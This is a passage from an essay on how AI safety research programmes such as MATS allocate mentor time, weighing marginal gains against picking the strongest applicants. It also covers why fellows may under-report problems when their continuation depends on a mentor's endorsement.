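Programmes have their own reasons to depart from the marginal rule. Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS picks the best people, who can become research leaders soonest, rather than "the people that we can have the largest delta for", meaning those it would improve most. Suppose one applicant would produce 8 units without a mentor and 10 with one, while another would produce 2 without and 6 with. By the marginal rule, the mentor should take the second, who gains 4 units instead of 2. Kidd's choice is better if the first applicant soon starts supervising others and adds more than 2 units through them. That is plausible for someone close to independence, but choosing the strongest applicants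 also lets a programme claim successes that would have happened anyway.

Mentees, too, may ask for less help than they need. A fellow needs the mentor's endorsement to continue into the extension, and Rocket and colleagues observed that this discourages fellows from admitting problems. A mentor who waits for requests will therefore spend too little time on the people who are stuck. MATS originally dealt with this by keeping its support staff separate from anyone who evaluated the fellows. Research managers report to mentors, but were meant to pass on what a fellow told them only if the fellow agreed.
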